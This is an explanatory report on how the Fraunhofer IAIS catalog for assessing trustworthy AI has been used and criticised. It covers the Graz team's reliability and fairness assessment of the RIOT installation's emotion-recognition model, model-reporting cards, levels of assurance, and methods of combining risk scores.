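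## Who has used and cited the catalog, and what do they say of it?

Fraunhofer IAIS reports that it has assessed many AI applications with the catalog, but its announcements don't name them. The fullest public account of an assessment probably comes from Graz, Austria, where researchers applied the catalog to an interactive art installation. Other researchers in Germany and Austria cite the catalog, usually as a thorough guide that takes a lot of work to use.

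The catalog is listed in Fraunhofer's publication repository and on arXiv, but these listings show only that it is available. Citations are stronger evidence because they show that researchers know the catalog, but they don't show that those researchers have used it to assess anything.

### What the institute reports

The catalog's foreword mentions pilot assessments with companies. Schmitz's conference talk, *AI Assessment as a Building Block for Operationalizing the AI Act*, also offered lessons from pilot assessments, but the published abstract doesn't name the companies or give results.

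In February 2025 Fraunhofer IAIS opened a department for AI assurance, headed by Poretschkin. In the press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), the institute called the catalog a kind of gold standard in Germany and said that many companies already used it to test AI systems. Poretschkin added that his team had examined many applications from different companies and industries. He is in a position to know, but his department sells assessments, and the release contains no figures or case descriptions that an outsider could check.

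According to the same release, the catalog has been taken up in international standardisation, though the institute doesn't name the standards. The institute also reports that MISSION KI, an initiative funded by Germany's federal digital ministry, builds on the catalog. Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024) describes MISSION KI's aim as developing quality and testing standards and a voluntary quality label for AI. The institute takes part in the initiative, so this is not independent adoption, but a label could reach companies that would not read a 160-page guideline.

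*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises feedback from industry partners in car making, finance and food production, and from interviews with certification experts, employees and developers. It reports that the catalog is widely used in Germany and that people regard it as a de facto standard, but it gives no usage figures. Although none of the three wrote the catalog, they work at another Fraunhofer institute, and two of the catalog's authors helped edit the volume in which the paper appeared. The paper is good evidence that German practitioners know the catalog, but it doesn't show how many have completed an assessment with it.

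The institute's *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for building trustworthiness checks into software development, and how it was introduced at BITMARCK, an IT provider for German health insurers. The method takes the six dimensions and the AI profile from the catalog, and adds data sheets, records of design decisions and a collection of metrics. BITMARCK's use of this method is not the same as a completed assessment under the catalog.

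### The art installation in Graz

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried to use the catalog to certify the software behind RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, the software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the story changes accordingly. The project was Autischer's bachelor thesis at Graz University of Technology, and the group also published it as a workshop paper, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025).

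They chose RIOT because its emotion recognition software, EmoPy, was open source and fairly well documented. The AI application was only the part that receives a centred webcam image and returns an emotion. They rated two dimensions low (transparency, and safety and security) and the other four medium. Of those four, they examined only reliability and fairness, to keep the work manageable.

The application didn't pass. The group judged that it performed well enough for its purpose but lacked robustness tests and complete documentation. It did worse on fairness, because nobody had defined a fairness metric or identified which groups might be disadvantaged. The development team had moved on years earlier, so nobody could fix these problems.

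In a second attempt, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model so they could test and change it. The rebuilt model was correct about 54% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among four emotions. But its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for a model with no preference. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.39.

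This was the main problem the documents had missed. EmoPy's documentation gave accuracy but not confidence, and the group had relied on that documentation when they judged the performance adequate in 2025. The finding applies to the rebuilt model, which Autischer and colleagues accept may not behave exactly like the original. The catalog has a risk area for uncertainty estimation, so an assessor working from documents should have noticed that the information was missing, but it took a test to find out how bad the number was.

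The group then built a larger network, added a third collection of images and trained the model on pictures altered to simulate poor lighting, head coverings and strands of hair.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the evaluation images also changed. The improved model passed the group's minimum of 60%, and the group concluded that it met the catalog's requirements for reliability and fairness.

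Both conclusions are open to challenge. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as a success, but the catalog's criterion is a realistic estimate of uncertainty, not high confidence. If 78.7% is the average over the test images, the model's confidence is now about ten percentage points too high. That is still better than before, when it was about 27 points too low.

In the fairness assessment, accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. The largest gap between races was 7.85 percentage points, which the group considered acceptable. But accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The group couldn't find more training images of older people, and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. Some of the demographic labels came from FairFace, a tool that estimates age, gender and race from a photograph,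 so these results partly depend on how accurate its estimates are.

Under the catalog's final rule, this shortfall is acceptable only if the remaining risk is negligible, because a shortage of photographs is not a conflict between dimensions. The group could argue that the risk is negligible because a wrong guess only changes the direction of a film. Anyone using the same model where its mistakes mattered would need a much better argument.

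The group also left out the dimensions of autonomy and control and of data protection again, this time because it was short of time, although both had a medium rating. Data protection is an odd omission for software that films people's faces. The result therefore covers only two dimensions of RIOT's software, not the whole application. The group acknowledges this limit and notes that assessing one's own system differs from an independent assessment.

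They still found the catalog useful. Its questions led them to collect demographic data and measure confidence, and much of the documentation came out of the development work. They recommend the catalog as preparation for the AI Act's conformity assessment, but it can't replace that assessment.

### A proposal for job matching

Two members of the Graz group also co-wrote *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on matching people with jobs. It proposes a system in which a chatbot asks candidates about their skills. Separate software agents then rank the possible matches from the points of view of the candidate, the company and a regulator, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

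Forster and colleagues propose using the catalog to organise the assessment of this system, from the AI profile to the criteria and evidence. They write that the catalog organised an earlier assessment effectively but that the process was "documentation-heavy". Their source is the group's 2025 workshop paper, so this judgement is not a second independent opinion. For the problems that testing revealed, they cite a 2026 conference paper by the same three people, apparently a later version of the study of the rebuilt model.

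Nobody has built or assessed the complete job-matching system yet. The system would be a hard test for the catalog, which assumes one AI component per application. Forster and colleagues want to examine the components both separately and together, including cases in which the agents disagree, and they would have to design much of that assessment themselves.

### Is it too long?

The most common complaint about the catalog is its size. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, researchers from two other Fraunhofer institutes, the University of Stuttgart and Audi call it the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI they know of, but warn that its length can make it cumbersome for practitioners. In 2025, the Graz group thought the detail made an assessor less likely to overlook something, but they also found nearly identical questions in different places and little guidance on how to answer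 them.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* proposes four "cards", which are short standard forms that developers complete as they go:

- The use-case card defines what the application is for.
- The data card describes the data that the developers collect.
- The model card covers the development of the model.
- The operation card covers the application in use.

Data cards and model cards already existed, so the paper updates them for the EU's requirements and adds the other two. The approach was tried on three use cases and revised after feedback from developers and people affected by the systems.

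The cards follow the order of development, while the catalog is organized by kind of risk. In the bank example, developers could record on the same data card that the training data has too few female applicants and that names were removed from it. The catalog puts the first under fairness and the second under data protection. Cards are easier for someone preparing a dataset, but an auditor who wants to know whether the application is fair may have to gather the answer from several of them.

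The practitioners whom Fresz and colleagues describe saw the catalog as a tool for final assessments that offers little support during development. Poretschkin and colleagues intended it for developers too, and the Graz group used it successfully during development. Scale may explain the difference, since the Graz researchers were improving a small model and working through only two dimensions. A company with a large system and several teams has much more to coordinate.

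The catalog does offer ways to reduce the work. Teams can skip dimensions rated low, which let the Graz group leave out two of the six, and they can use the identifiers to avoid repeating documents. But these provisions help least when the stakes are highest. The bank in the lending example, for instance, can't skip fairness, reliability or data protection.

The institute's newer methods address the order of the work more than the amount. Its 2024 framework for implementing the AI Act divides the requirements into more than 80 controls and assigns them to phases of development. That is still a lot of controls, but developers meet each one when they can act on it. Fink and colleagues likewise fit their checks into the developers' normal routine.

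### Documents and tests

Autischer and colleagues also objected that the catalog focuses only on documentation and never deals directly with code. They consider it nearly impossible to use for a project that is little more than code. This is slightly too harsh, because some of the catalog's measures call for test reports. But an assessor can complete the procedure without running the model.

Two of the catalog's authors largely accept this point in a later white paper, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, which distinguishes three levels of assurance:

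- At level 1, the assessor checks documents, for example with the catalog.
- At level 2, qualified assessors also carry out technical tests.
- At level 3, the developers must also present a formal argument that they have mitigated all the AI risks. The white paper notes that such arguments are not yet established for every kind of model.

The Certified AI project has developed prototype tools for the second level. Fraunhofer's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023) explains that the tools' assessment criteria are based on the catalog. One tool, ScrutinAI, helps an analyst search for weaknesses in a model. The analyst explores the model's outputs, forms a hypothesis about where it fails and then examines the relevant subset of the data. For example, the analyst can check whether a model that detects disease in CT scans recognises some abnormalities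 less reliably than others.

Another tool, AIBench, compares several models over repeated runs and uses statistical tests to show whether the differences are likely to be real. A third, called uncertAInty, lets a neural network estimate its uncertainty in a given situation, so the software around it can switch to a fallback or hand the decision to a person. The documents for EmoPy had left out uncertainty estimation. The tools share a software framework that stores versions of the models, data and tests so another assessor can repeat the work.

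Technical tests make an assessment more convincing, but they don't reduce the paperwork, because level 2 includes everything in level 1. The institute hopes to limit the extra effort through automation.

### Is there too much room for judgement?

The catalog sets no thresholds and gives no formula for combining the dimensions into a verdict. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024), which shares some authors with the catalog, examines how twelve frameworks handle that combination.

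To find the frameworks, the authors searched an OECD database for countries that are especially active in regulating AI. They also searched the websites of the EU institutions and consulted earlier reviews. They excluded purely academic proposals, company publications and questionnaires with no method of evaluating the answers. They then compared the frameworks on four points:

- how they define risk, including whether they count benefits and how much risk they tolerate
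- whether the application's setting affects how the dimensions are combined
- whether they assign numbers to risks
- how much guidance they give on combining risks or making trade-offs

Most frameworks encourage assessors to score risks numerically, but few include a method for combining the scores. The comparison found three numerical methods: taking the highest score, averaging the scores, and adding some sets while subtracting others. None adjusts the weight of a dimension to suit the application.

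The choice of method can decide the result. If an application scores 1 for risk in five dimensions and 5, the worst score, in the sixth, its average is about 1.7, which looks low, but its highest score is 5. For unacceptable risks, the catalog's final rule works like taking the highest score, since a single one is enough to fail the application.

The comparison places the catalog among the frameworks that adapt to the setting but give no complete formula. The protection requirement works as a basic weighting, because a dimension with a low rating drops out. The catalog offers some measurable indicators, such as how thoroughly personal data have been anonymised, but the assessor has to choose the metrics and justify them. A scheme known as VCIO, at the other extreme, gives fixed scores to observable features and combines them by fixed rules. Its results are easier to compare, but it takes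 little account of the application's purpose.

The paper concedes that frameworks like the catalog require a lot of effort and depend more on the assessor's interpretation. It defends them on the grounds that no single fixed formula can deal with every application. This is a reasonable argument against a universal formula, but it doesn't rule out firmer rules for a particular use.

They recommend that specialists in ethics, law and the relevant field agree on a profile for each field, setting out how much each dimension matters and taking the application's benefits into account. An assessor could depart from this profile but would have to justify it. They also want standard lists of possible failures, metrics and tests for each type of model or function. A profile for consumer lending could settle in advance how the bank should weigh fairness against accuracy, but it would still need a rule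 on the size of the gap between men and women before two assessors could be expected to reach the same verdict.
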